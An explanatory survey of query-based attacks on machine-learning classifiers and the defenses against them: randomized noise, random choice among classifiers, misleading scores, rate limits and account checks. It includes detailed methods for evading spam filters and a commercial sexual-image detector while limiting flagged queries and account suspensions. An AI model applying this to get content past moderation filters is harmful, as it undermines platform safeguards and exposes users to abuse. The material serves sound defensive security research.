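To stop attackers from averaging away the noise, the defender can compute it from the input and a secret key, using a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The same input then always gets the same answer, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

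The result is a deterministic classifier with a ragged boundary, so the lower bounds for noisy search no longer apply. If the attacker bisects between a blocked and an allowed input, every answer is correct for the classifier in use, and the search ends at a real crossing, though it may not be the one closest to the original message. The ragged boundary is generally not convex, so the method of checking corners is no longer guaranteed to work.

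The attacker can also send near-copies of an input instead of repeating it exactly. Changing one pixel by one brightness level, or adding a space to the end of a message, creates a new input that gets new noise. Averaging over near-copies works almost as well as averaging over repeated answers, as long as the copies differ by much less than the precision the attacker wants. The defender can round inputs before computing the noise, so that near-copies get the same noise. But then the noise only shifts the boundary by a fixed amount in each small region, and bisection finds the shifted boundary.

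Another drawback of keyed noise for the defender is that an input that gets through once keeps getting through until the key changes, whereas with independent noise it may fail the next time. At a flip rate of 0.1, the spammer needs about ten near-copies of the original message to find one that always gets through, so the MAC falls almost to zero. In a fuzzy strip, about eight near-copies are enough at a point where only 12% of inputs get through, which is half a strip's width closer to the original message than the 50% point. Changing the key frequently makes such finds less useful, but a key that changes with every query brings back independent noise.

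### Choosing among classifiers at random

A defender can also train several classifiers and pick one at random for each query. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) asked how well an attacker can copy such a system and when a defender should use one.

The first case is a single fixed classifier. A family of classifiers is efficiently learnable if some training method gets close to the family's best member using a polynomial number of examples and polynomial time. If the defender trained a spam filter from such a family, the attacker can collect ordinary messages, label them with the filter's verdicts, and run the same training method. The filter itself belongs to the family and fits these labels perfectly, so the method produces a copy that is as accurate as the attacker likes. This applies to any efficiently learnable family, convex or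 not.

However, the copy is accurate only on average over ordinary messages, so it may still be inaccurate around the particular message a spammer wants to send. The theorem therefore does not show how many queries near-optimal evasion takes.

With two classifiers chosen at random, a single copy cannot match the system exactly. Suppose the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the defender uses the less accurate one with probability q. Even with unlimited data, the best copy in the families that the defender used disagrees with the system's verdicts at a rate of

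Δ · min(q, 1 − q)

This is largest when q = ½. But Δ cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, so the defender gains little by choosing at random between two accurate classifiers. If their error rates are 3% and 5% and they disagree on 6% of inputs, the copy's verdict is wrong 3% of the time.

Vorobeychik and Li observed this with naive Bayes and support vector machine filters trained on email from the company Enron. (A support vector machine places the boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes.) They divided the features into two sets, trained one filter on each, and switched between the filters at random. Switching made the copies less accurate, but the advantage faded as the defender used more training data, probably because the two filters became more alike.

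They then worked out the best value of q for a defender who wants to make copying hard without losing too much accuracy. Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the less and the more accurate classifier, and let β be the weight on making copying hard. The defender maximizes

β · Δ · min(q, 1 − q) − (1 − β) · [ e₂ + q · (e₁ − e₂) ]

Between q = 0 and q = ½ this is a straight line, and beyond ½ it can only fall. The best choice is therefore q = ½ if β · Δ exceeds (1 − β) · (e₁ − e₂), and q = 0 if it is smaller. A value in between, which favours the better classifier without always using it, is never the unique best choice. With the error rates above, the defender should choose between the two classifiers with equal probability if β is above 25%, and always use the better one if β is below 25%.

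The same two policies recur when Vorobeychik and Li model the attack itself. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one classifier and finds an input that evades it. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ if the defender uses the other. The defender should then choose each classifier with equal probability, whatever their error rates, but the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 97% in the example. An attacker who finds an input that evades both classifiers always succeeds.

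In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker affects many inputs at once without choosing them carefully, and the defender usually does best to always use the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li regard spam as closer to this case and phishing aimed at particular people as closer to a targeted attack. Neither model includes the number of queries, so both are more directly relevant to whether random choice is worth the lost accuracy than to how long a search takes.

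In 2014, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a version of random choice for support vector machines. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence* (Madani, 2021) describes how the defender trains many machines with slightly different training settings and picks one at random for each query. The machines give the same answer for inputs far from their boundaries and different answers for those nearby, so the system has a fuzzy boundary whose width depends on how much the machines differ. In experiments, this made the boundaries harder to locate.

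*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) found that the defense was more resistant to existing attacks that construct each new query to learn as much as possible, but did not withstand passive learning, in which the attacker gathers labeled examples and trains a classifier on them. Passive learning spreads its queries over the input space, where most verdicts are consistent, while a search for the boundary concentrates them where the verdicts are random.

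### Evading randomized convex classifiers

Madani addressed the 2010 question directly. In his setting, the defender draws from a fixed set of classifiers that each have one convex class, and the attacker wants a low-cost input that evades detection with at least a chosen probability.

Madani's attack searches along each feature in turn. It uses Gaussian process regression to fit a smooth curve to the estimated chance that a query is blocked, and to calculate the uncertainty at every point. The attacker sends repeated queries where the uncertainty is greatest, updates the curve, and stops once the remaining uncertainty is small. Madani puts the total on the order of 2D · K queries, where D is the number of features and K is a constant that depends on the type of curve. He concludes that randomization increases the number of queries by a constant factor, but that the number remains polynomial.

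He tested this on two toy problems, one with a single feature and three possible thresholds (3, 4 and 5), and the other with two features and three circular boundaries (radii of 5, 6 and 7). The older search for fixed classifiers used 34 and 57 queries, but stopped an average of 0.6 and 1.6 units short of the change needed to evade every classifier. Madani's attack used 122 and 254 queries, about four times as many, with average errors of 0.002 and 0.55. These tests are too small to show how K behaves with hundreds of features.

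A simpler argument supports the same conclusion for an attacker who wants to evade every classifier in the set. The attacker sends each input several times and counts it as blocked if any copy is blocked. With three equally likely classifiers, an input that only one of them blocks gets through all 12 repetitions less than 1% of the time. With ten classifiers, getting below 1% takes 44 repetitions. Repetition therefore turns the randomized system into a nearly deterministic one that blocks whatever any of its members would block. If that combined blocked class is convex, the earlier search over corners works with roughly 12 or 44 times as many queries, plus some extra repetitions to keep the chance of an error low over the whole search.

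Madani sets aside the case in which each classifier's allowed class is convex, because it leads to a non-convex problem with no known polynomial method. That is true for an attacker who would accept, say, a 50% chance of evading detection. But an attacker who wants to evade every classifier needs an input that all of them allow, and the set of such inputs is convex because it is an intersection of convex sets. Given one such input to start from, the attacker can use the D⁵ method with repeated queries. Neither argument resolves the case in which each blocked class is convex but their combination is not. No polynomial method follows from them for that case, nor does a proof that one is impossible.

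Madani has since worked on defenses. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on different subsets of features, with noise added to the training data, and had about three of them, chosen at random, decide each query. They used 600 synthetic examples with ten features, and attacked the ensemble with Nelson and colleagues' search along feature directions, which was designed for fixed classifiers.

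The full defense cut the attack's success rate from 100% against a single support vector machine to 32.5%, and raised accuracy on unaltered inputs from 94.2% to 96.5%. Random choice accounted for little of this improvement. When Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues removed only the random choice, the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time and accuracy stayed the same. Random choice had a clearer effect on query counts. The defense took more queries to evade than the single machine in 78% of cases with random choice and 65.5% without it. An attacker who repeated queries, as in Madani's earlier work, would probably have succeeded more often.

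## How much does noise slow attacks on neural networks?

Most of the evidence on randomized defenses for neural networks comes from experiments, because the theorems on convex classes do not apply. A defender can add random noise to the input, to the values one layer passes to the next, or to the scores the service returns. The service draws fresh noise for every query, and the network needs no retraining. The amounts are small; if brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for fully bright, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically shifts a pixel by two or three brightness levels out of 255.

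### Why a little noise spoils a slope estimate

Score-based attacks usually compare the classifier's margin at two nearby points. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed a defense that adds Gaussian noise to every input. Under this defense, the attacker's gradient estimate from one random direction u becomes

ĝ = [(m(x + μu + νv₁) − m(x + νv₂)) / μ] · u

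where m is the margin, μ is the size of the attacker's probe, ν is the size of the defender's noise, and v₁ and v₂ are the random draws for the two queries.

Over such short distances the margin changes almost in a straight line. The probe then changes it by an amount proportional to μ, and the two draws of noise together change it by an amount proportional to √2 · ν. An attacker who shrinks the probe to measure the slope more precisely also shrinks the signal, while the noise stays the same size. The damage therefore depends on the ratio α = ν/μ. In the straight-line approximation, the noise makes a helpful change look harmful, or the reverse, with probability

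(1/π) · arctan(√2 · α)

and an attacker who averages over many random directions needs 1 + 2α² times as many queries for an equally accurate estimate. The 1 is there because the estimate is imprecise even without a defense: a single random direction reveals little about a gradient with 150,000 components. Noise much smaller than the probe adds almost nothing to that imprecision.

| α = ν/μ | Chance of a wrong comparison | Query multiplier, straight-line approximation | Growth of Qin and colleagues' bound |
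|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 30% | 3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 48% | 201 | 229 |
| 20 | 49% | 801 | 858 |

### What the theorem proves

The last column comes from a theorem about attacks that estimate a gradient and step along it. Qin and colleagues proved that such an attack needs at most on the order of

(α + √2/2)² · d³L⁵R / (εδ²)

queries. Here d is the number of input values, L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change, and R is the largest change the attacker may make to the image. The attacker's probing may blur the margin by at most ε, and the search ends when the average squared gradient has fallen to δ. Qin and colleagues conclude that the defender should make the noise larger than the probe.

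The advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the theorem, which gives an upper bound on the number of queries one kind of attack needs. That bound can rise while the actual number stays the same. Proving that attackers need more queries would require a lower bound, an objection Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) raise in *Dashed Line Defense*. The upper bound is also very high. For an ImageNet image, d³ is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, while NES averaged about 1,000 queries against an undefended network in Qin and colleagues' own tests. The theorem also guarantees only that the attack reaches a point where the margin is nearly flat, which need not be an adversarial example.

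A companion theorem covers attacks such as Square Attack, which accept or reject one change at a time. It shows that the probability of a wrong comparison is at most 2Lν√d/|h|, where h is the true change in the margin. But for a random probe, |h| is itself at most about Lμ√d, so the bound is never much below 2α, twice the ratio of noise size to probe size. Once the noise is half the size of the probe, the bound reaches 1 and no longer constrains the probability.

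The multipliers in the third column show a real increase in the number of queries an attacker needs, but they apply to only one way of estimating a gradient. The attacker can also lower them by choosing a different μ.

### Choosing a larger probe

Making the probe ten times larger improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as repeating every query 100 times, without extra queries. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, NES almost never failed when the noise size ν and the probe size μ were both 0.01. NES probes in opposite directions, which doubles the signal, so by the straight-line approximation it needs only about 50% more queries with noise of this size.

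Large probes also make attacks less effective, because the margin curves and its value at a distant point is a poor guide to the slope at x. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit, an attack that carries its gradient estimate over from one step to the next, from 5.0% to 25.7%. For Square Attack, Qin and colleagues treated the size of the squares as μ, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

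The defender therefore wants noise larger than any probe that still works well, but that much noise lowers accuracy. With ν = 0.02, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet and from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues tuned the probe and the number of repetitions to favor each attack. Against the defended ImageNet network, Square Attack still succeeded on 89.9% of images, NES on 75.5%, SignHunter (which flips the sign of the change in blocks of pixels) on 68.6%, and Bandit on 46.4%. Without the defense, all four succeeded on at least 97%.

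Defenders can add more noise to a network that tolerates it better. Qin and colleagues briefly retrained the ImageNet network on noisy images and raised ν to 0.05. NES then succeeded on 57.9% of images and Square Attack on 85.4%, and the network's accuracy was 71.2%. The same noise was more effective at protecting an adversarially trained network. It cut Square Attack's success rate from 84.1% to 61.4% and that of NES from 27.6% to 13.6%, while accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.2%.

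### Repeating queries

An attacker can also send each query several times and average the scores. An attack that already averages over many random directions gains more from trying new directions, because a new direction averages out the defender's noise just as well as a repetition does and also adds information about the gradient. Repetition makes more sense for Square Attack, which must accept or reject each change before trying the next.

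Qin and colleagues' results mostly fit this. They gave every attack 10,000 queries against noise of ν = 0.02. With ten repetitions instead of none, Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet rose from 64.7% to 82.9%, while that of NES fell from 23.8% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10 both rose, Square Attack from 69.9% to 87.9% and NES from 51.6% to 55.7%. The NES rates are low in large part because its probe, at μ = 0.001, was 20 times smaller than the noise.

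Defenders have also argued that averaging fails in principle. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) points out that a network is not linear, so its average score over noisy copies of an image differs from its score for the clean image. The paper's example is the function F(x) = x·x, the sum of the squared input values. Its true value at zero is 0, but its average there under noise of size σ is dσ², where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet image and σ = 0.01, the error is about 15.

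In this example the error is the same at every x, so it doesn't change the slope, which is all the attacker needs. In a real network the error varies from input to input. But the attacker has to fool the noisy service, not the clean network behind it, and the average describes how the noisy service behaves. The same reply applies to Qin and colleagues' theorem on averaging, in which part of the bound remains no matter how many times the attacker repeats a query.

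### Noise in the scores and in the hidden layers

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, left the input alone and added Gaussian noise to the returned probabilities. The defender can work out the cost to ordinary users from the scores. If the top class leads a rival by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the rival overtakes it with probability

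Φ(−δ / (√2 · σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The published formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation.) With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 is almost always safe, but a lead of 0.1 is lost about a quarter of the time.

Input noise and the attacker's probe both change the score less where its slope is gentle. Output noise has the same size everywhere, so it disrupts attacks most where the scores hardly change. It especially disrupts attacks that use logarithms of the scores, because noise of size 0.001 can double the runner-up class's probability or reduce it to zero if the true value is 0.001.

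Khan and colleagues found that noise of σ = 0.001 was enough to block ZOO, an early attack that estimates the slope one pixel at a time. ZOO still failed when it averaged over as many as 100 repetitions, which is not very surprising, because 100 repetitions shrink the noise only tenfold and changing a single pixel barely moves the score. Against a version of NES on 100 ImageNet images, σ = 0.01 cut the success rate from 100% to 73%, and σ = 0.1 cut it to 2%. The adaptive attackers in these tests repeated queries and ran for longer, but a larger probe would have countered the noise with fewer queries.

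Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, put the noise in the hidden layers. In the straight-line approximation, their theorem amounts to a chance of a wrong comparison of

(1/π) · arctan(√2 · α · G_h / G_x)

where G_h is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the hidden values and G_x is its length with respect to the input. For input noise the last ratio is 1, which gives the earlier formula. A defender can look for a layer where the ratio is high for images that the network classifies confidently, so that the noise confuses attackers more than it harms accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ratio rises as an image moves towards an adversarial example. However large it becomes, the chance of a wrong comparison never exceeds one half.

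They compared hidden-layer noise with input noise after adjusting both to reduce accuracy by about the same amount. The choice of network mattered far more than where the noise was added. With about one point of accuracy lost on ImageNet, VGG19 still classified 21.6% of images correctly after 10,000 queries of Square Attack with hidden-layer noise, and 6.9% with input noise. On ResNet-50, input noise did slightly better, with 39.5% against 36.0%. DeiT, which uses the newer transformer design, kept 69.1% with hidden-layer noise and 67.2% with input noise.

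Averaging repeated answers weakened both defenses, hidden-layer noise and input noise. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 classified about 54% of images correctly with either kind of noise after 1,000 ordinary queries of Square Attack. After 10,000 queries with ten repetitions each, its accuracy was 21.1% with hidden-layer noise and 13.3% with input noise. VGG19's accuracy after the corresponding attack was 23.1% with hidden-layer noise and 3.2% with input noise.

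### Hard-label attacks

Noise in the input or hidden layers also changes some predicted labels, most often near the decision boundary, where hard-label attacks send most of their queries. Byun and colleagues measured this for their Small Noise Defense, which has the same design as Random Noise Defense and can be implemented in one line of code. With σ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the noise changed the label on about 25% of attack queries but only 2.1% of ordinary images.

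HopSkipJump succeeded on 99.6% of ImageNet images within 20,000 queries against an undefended network, but on 8.4% with noise of σ = 0.01. The noise reduced the network's accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. The average success rate of six existing attacks, some using labels and some using scores, dropped from 87.9% to 10.0%. The noise did not stop an attack that used gradients from surrogate models to guide its queries.

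HopSkipJump was easy to disrupt with noise, however, because its default probe is tiny. When the current image is at an ℓ2 distance of 5 from an ImageNet original, the probe is about 0.00003 long. Noise with σ = 0.01 is about 3.9 long, more than 100,000 times the length of the probe. Byun and colleagues' adaptive attacker repeated each query and took a majority vote, apparently without changing the probe.

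Even so, voting over repeated queries helped the attacker once the query budget was large enough. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 22.7% of images without repetition and 18.2% with five repetitions. With 50,000 queries, both versions succeeded on about 29%. With 200,000, the success rate was 31.0% without repetition and 46.6% with 20 repetitions.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts the HopSkipJump attack to noisy classifiers. Each round begins with a binary search, designed to handle noisy answers, between the current image and the original. The search locates the decision boundary and estimates how sharply the chance of each label changes there and how often labels flip regardless of position.

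The attack then calculates how many queries it needs to estimate a direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. For labels that flip with probability p at a sharp boundary, the multiplier is

1 / (1 − 2p)²

which is 1.2 for p = 0.05, 1.6 for p = 0.1 and 25 for p = 0.4. The binary search stops when one more query there would save less than one query in the direction estimate. PopSkipJump also uses a much larger probe, about 1,700 times HopSkipJump's default on CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had checked that HopSkipJump worked about as well with the larger probe on undefended networks.

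The first experiment used handwritten digits with randomly flipped labels. The measure of success was the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along the direction the attack had found, so a smaller distance is better for the attacker.

| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
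| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

At the 5% and 10% flip rates, PopSkipJump used about a third more queries than plain HopSkipJump but fewer than half as many as the majority vote.

PopSkipJump did as well against published defenses that resize images at random, add noise to them, or switch off random parts of the network. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it found changes about as small as those HopSkipJump finds on the same networks without a defense. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defenses offer almost no extra robustness. But they base this on the size of the change, and the attack sometimes needed a million queries at the highest noise levels. Noise that strong would be an obstacle to attacking a service that charges for queries, if its customers could accept less reliable answers.

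### Attackers who simply try again

An attacker may not need to search at all. Noise occasionally makes the service misclassify an image that it usually gets right, and the attacker can keep submitting that image until it does. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, then k tries produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − s)^k

If each try independently succeeds with probability s = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten tries and 95% after 59. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

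One experiment used randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image, the researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. They compared this with a version that used the same noise patterns for every query. The share of images that the random version classified correctly on every try kept falling as the number of tries grew, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. The fixed version gave the same answer each time, so its accuracy stayed level.

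How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. One success is enough to get a forbidden image onto a website, but malware that several machines scan separately has to evade every scan. Failed tries can also get accounts suspended. At s = 0.05, the attacker can expect 19 failures before the first success, which would use up about two accounts on a service that suspends them after ten violations. The formula applies to one image at a time, and an average error rate of 2% could mean that every image fails occasionally, or that a few images fail often and the rest never do.

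Noise also helps an attacker whose search stopped short of the boundary. If an altered image fools the service only 20% of the time, ten submissions have an 89% chance of fooling it at least once. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in defenses against white-box attackers but acknowledge that it can hinder query attacks. Fixing the noise for each input keeps the attacker from gaining anything by resubmitting the same image, but the attacker can send near-copies instead, as with the keyed noise discussed earlier.

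### Where the older results stand in 2026

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) re-tested the main designs side by side. The table gives the success rates of attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using up to 10,000 queries and changing no pixel by more than 0.05. The output-noise defense is Aithal and Li's 2022 design, which adds noise to the logits, the raw scores from which the network calculates probabilities.

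| Defense | Accuracy lost, in points | NES | Bandit | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.9 | 97% | 53% | 86% | 64% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 | 84% | 53% | 75% | 52% |
| Output noise | 2.2 | 78% | 82% | 88% | 76% |
| Hidden-layer noise | 0.2 | 80% | 68% | 78% | 58% |

These figures are much worse for the defender than those of Byun and colleagues, who reported a success rate of about 15% for Bandit against the same input noise of 0.01. Part of the difference is that Byun and colleagues set a tighter limit on the attacker. They allowed changes with an ℓ2 length of at most 5, while a change of 0.05 to every pixel value has a length of about 19. They also did not test NES or Square Attack, the attacks that worked best against input noise.

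Noise added few queries to the Square Attack runs it failed to stop. With ν = 0.02, successful attacks averaged 179 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended network. The noise therefore stops some attacks altogether and lets the others succeed with few queries, rather than slowing every attack by a similar factor.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tried averaging on CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 rounds of Square Attack. Repeating each query ten times raised the success rate from 57% to 83% against input noise of 0.01, from 57% to 70% against output noise, and from 59% to 72% against hidden-layer noise. Against the input noise, successful attacks averaged 1,829 queries, which would have cost about $4 at Clarifai's 2018 price. But an attacker who can make more queries may not need averaging. When the plain attack could use 10,000 queries to try new changes, it did about as well, with success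 rates of 90%, 66% and 71% against the three kinds of noise.

When the attacker has fewer queries, noise still protects a good share of images. Fu and colleagues gave Square Attack 2,500 queries on ImageNet images that the undefended networks classified correctly. With ν = 0.02, WideResNet-50 still classified 53% of them correctly, compared with 2% without noise. For MaxViT, a newer network that is harder to attack even without noise, the figures were 73% and 15%. They also tried versions of the attack that sometimes accept a worse image or reverse direction when they get stuck. None did clearly better against this noise than the ordinary version, but none averaged repeated queries.

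### Misleading scores

Newer defenses avoid the loss of accuracy by changing the scores while keeping the top class. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by one random factor per query. Factors between 0.5 and 1,000 cut Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet to 49% and SignHunter's to 21%. Repeating each query ten times raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 36% to 43%.

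An attacker can do better than averaging against this defense, however. Every logit has the same factor, so the factor cancels when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. A single query then gives a noise-free measure of how close the top two classes are, relative to the rest. If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can use differences between their logarithms instead, unless a large factor has rounded the top probability to 1 and the others to 0.

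Deterministic methods have a mixed record. AAA, a 2022 defense, reshapes the margin so that the attacker's search goes the wrong way in places and gets stuck. In 2026, two groups countered it in the same way, by switching direction whenever progress stopped. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, but it also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

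Fu and colleagues responded with a defense that breaks the margin into short segments, some rising and some falling, so that an attacker can't rely on either direction. Under the most successful of their four versions of Square Attack, WideResNet-50 still classified 61% of images correctly. They also proved that an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements and takes small steps is very unlikely to succeed, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers only this type of attacker and a randomized version of the defense.

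Javeri and colleagues steer the attacker's estimate away from the true gradient, and report lower attack success rates than earlier defenses with no loss of accuracy. Their theorem, like that of Qin and colleagues, gives an upper bound on the attacker's remaining error. Both groups interpret a higher bound as stronger protection, but an upper bound does not show that attackers must use more queries.

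None of these score-changing methods affects an attacker who uses only the labels. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this because they expect hard-label attacks to need thousands of queries, but DPAttack often needs only a few dozen on an undefended network. At best, distorting the scores leaves the attacker with only the label, which a service could achieve more simply by returning no scores.

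## What do rate limits, fees and account checks achieve?

Rate limits, fees and account checks affect attackers who use only labels as much as those who use scores. If an attack needs Q queries and the service allows r queries per account per day, an attacker with A accounts needs

days = Q / (r · A)

and pays

cost = Q · p + A · a

where p is the price of a query and a is the price of an account. The price of an account includes whatever it takes to pass the service's checks, such as a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity.

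The table shows this calculation for a limit of 1,000 queries a day, assuming that queries cost $1.50 per thousand, somewhat below Clarifai's 2018 price, and that accounts cost $5 each.

| Queries | Accounts | Days | Query fees | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 1.5 | $2.25 | $7.25 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0.05 | $2.25 | $152.25 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 30 | $45 | $50 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 1 | $45 | $195 |

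An attacker needs only two accounts to finish the smaller attack in a day. Using thirty accounts for the larger attack shortens it from a month to a day and costs an extra $145.

An attacker who wants to finish within T days needs about Q/(r·T) accounts, so the cost becomes

cost ≈ Q · [ p + a / (r · T) ]

The limit therefore raises the price of each query. If accounts cost $5, it adds $5 per thousand queries to a one-day attack and about 17 cents per thousand to a 30-day attack. A strict limit adds almost nothing if accounts are free. An attacker can also reuse accounts that the service has not closed, which spreads their price over many attacks.

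A rate limit does not change how fast the number of queries grows as the classifier becomes more complex. The filter with 1,000 features and a convex blocked class took up to 16,000 queries to evade, which would take one account 16 days and thirty accounts 13 hours. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the queries, and the attacker can offset that by doubling the accounts. By contrast, each extra character in a password multiplies the number of guesses, while the owner only has to type one more character. Halving a rate limit only doubles the number of accounts the attacker needs, and it also halves every customer's allowance.

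The most efficient attacks may never reach the rate limit. DPAttack averages 180 queries per image, so a single account limited to 1,000 queries a day could disguise about five images a day.

### When a limit is enough

A rate limit can defeat an attack that has to finish quickly. If a phishing message is useful for only two days, or the defender replaces the filter every week, a search that takes a month is too slow. The attacker then has to use more accounts to finish in time, and the larger attack in the table needs 15 to finish in two days.

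However, frequent retraining has its own risk. Nelson and colleagues considered a filter that periodically retrains on the messages it receives, including the attacker's queries. If the defender labels all of those queries as spam, the filter may become hard to evade. But some of the queries resemble legitimate mail, so the filter may also start blocking legitimate mail, which is a different kind of successful attack. They left open whether such a filter would settle on the right boundary.

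Expensive identities also make a rate limit effective. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day and requires a verified identity that costs the attacker $1,000, making 30,000 queries in one day requires 30 accounts, which cost $30,000. But an attacker who can wait a month needs only one account.

Some classifiers have no accounts, so an attacker can't get more queries by opening new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues mention phones that authenticate their owners and self-driving cars, which an attacker may have to query in person. If a phone requires its passcode after five failed face scans, the attacker gets five tries. Without such a lockout, an attacker who presents one new printed image every minute, nonstop, needs 25 hours for 1,500 queries and about three weeks for 30,000.

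For ordinary online services, strict limits most affect honest customers who need to send many queries. With a limit of 1,000 photographs a day, a shop would need 100 days to label 100,000 product photographs. Large platforms set their limits far above what most people use. Facebook, for example, allows 1,000 photographs in an album. A service can give trusted customers a higher limit, but attackers then gain the most from faking those accounts.

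### When flagged queries cost more

Because flagged queries can get an account suspended, counting all queries alike can make the worse attack look better.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested two attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 test images. One was RayS, a hard-label attack that flips the sign of the change in rectangular blocks of pixels. The other was their own version of RayS, designed to avoid flagged queries. To reach a median change of 32 brightness levels out of 255, RayS used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The new version used 311 queries, 38% more, but only 79 were flagged, fewer than half as many.

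Meta bars an account from posting for one day after seven violations. If the attacker abandons each account at that point, RayS uses up 25 accounts and the new version 12. An attacker willing to wait out that day could continue to ten violations, when Meta imposes a 30-day restriction, and would need 18 accounts with RayS or 8 with the new version. The images were noticeably changed in both cases but kept their sexual content. Debenedetti and colleagues think this detector was harder to evade than their other targets because it accepted only whole brightness levels, which ruled out very fine adjustments.

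The detector was a paid service that was meant to receive sexual images and charged the same for every query. If a social network relies on a detector that anyone can pay to use, an attacker can do the whole search by querying the detector directly, then upload only the finished image to the network.

The attacker makes fewer flagged queries by replacing bisection with a step-by-step search for the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this search to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker limited to one flagged query can start from an image that the classifier allows and move towards the original in small steps until a query is flagged. With two flagged queries, the attacker can take large steps until the first, go back one large step, and continue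 in small steps until the second.

The table compares these methods for a line divided into 1,000 intervals. It shows average costs, where one unit is the base cost of a query. The last three columns assume that a flagged query costs an extra 10, 100 or 1,000 units.

| Method | Average queries | Flagged | Extra 10 | Extra 100 | Extra 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 5 | 60 | 510 | 5,010 |
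| Small steps only | 500 | 1 | 510 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Large steps, then small | 33 | 2 | 53 | 233 | 2,033 |

Only searches along a line can be improved in this way. When an attack checks single points in random directions around the boundary, about half the checks are flagged, and the attacker couldn't choose better points without already knowing the boundary's shape. HopSkipJump relies mostly on such checks. To reduce the number of flagged queries, Debenedetti and colleagues replaced its direction estimate with that of an older attack, OPT, which searches along a line in each random direction to measure the distance to the boundary.

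The next table gives approximate medians for attacks on an ImageNet network, where the class the attacker tries to evade is treated as forbidden. The numbers of accounts are based on the assumption that each account lasts for ten flagged queries. RayS limits the change to any one pixel value, while the other attacks limit the ℓ2 distance, so its figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

| Attack | Flagged queries | Other queries | Accounts |
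|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 953 | 799 | 96 |
| HopSkipJump, small steps and OPT's estimate | 611 | 1.1 million | 62 |
| OPT | 4,975 | 4,756 | 498 |
| OPT, small steps | 686 | 1.7 million | 69 |
| OPT, large steps then small | 1,216 | 22,000 | 122 |
| RayS | 244 | 84 | 25 |
| RayS, small steps | 103 | 290 | 11 |
| RayS, large steps then small | 138 | 77 | 14 |

Both modified versions of RayS also stop a search early once they find a clear improvement. The version with large steps makes fewer flagged queries and fewer unflagged queries than the original, so it is cheaper no matter how much a flagged query costs.

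The change makes HopSkipJump cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Meta's and X's rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the modified attack may or may not be cheaper. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, the modified attack's 62 accounts would need nearly eight days to send 1.1 million queries. Salmani and colleagues estimate that a million unflagged queries would take about 400 accounts, but they assume that the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit instead of waiting until the next day.

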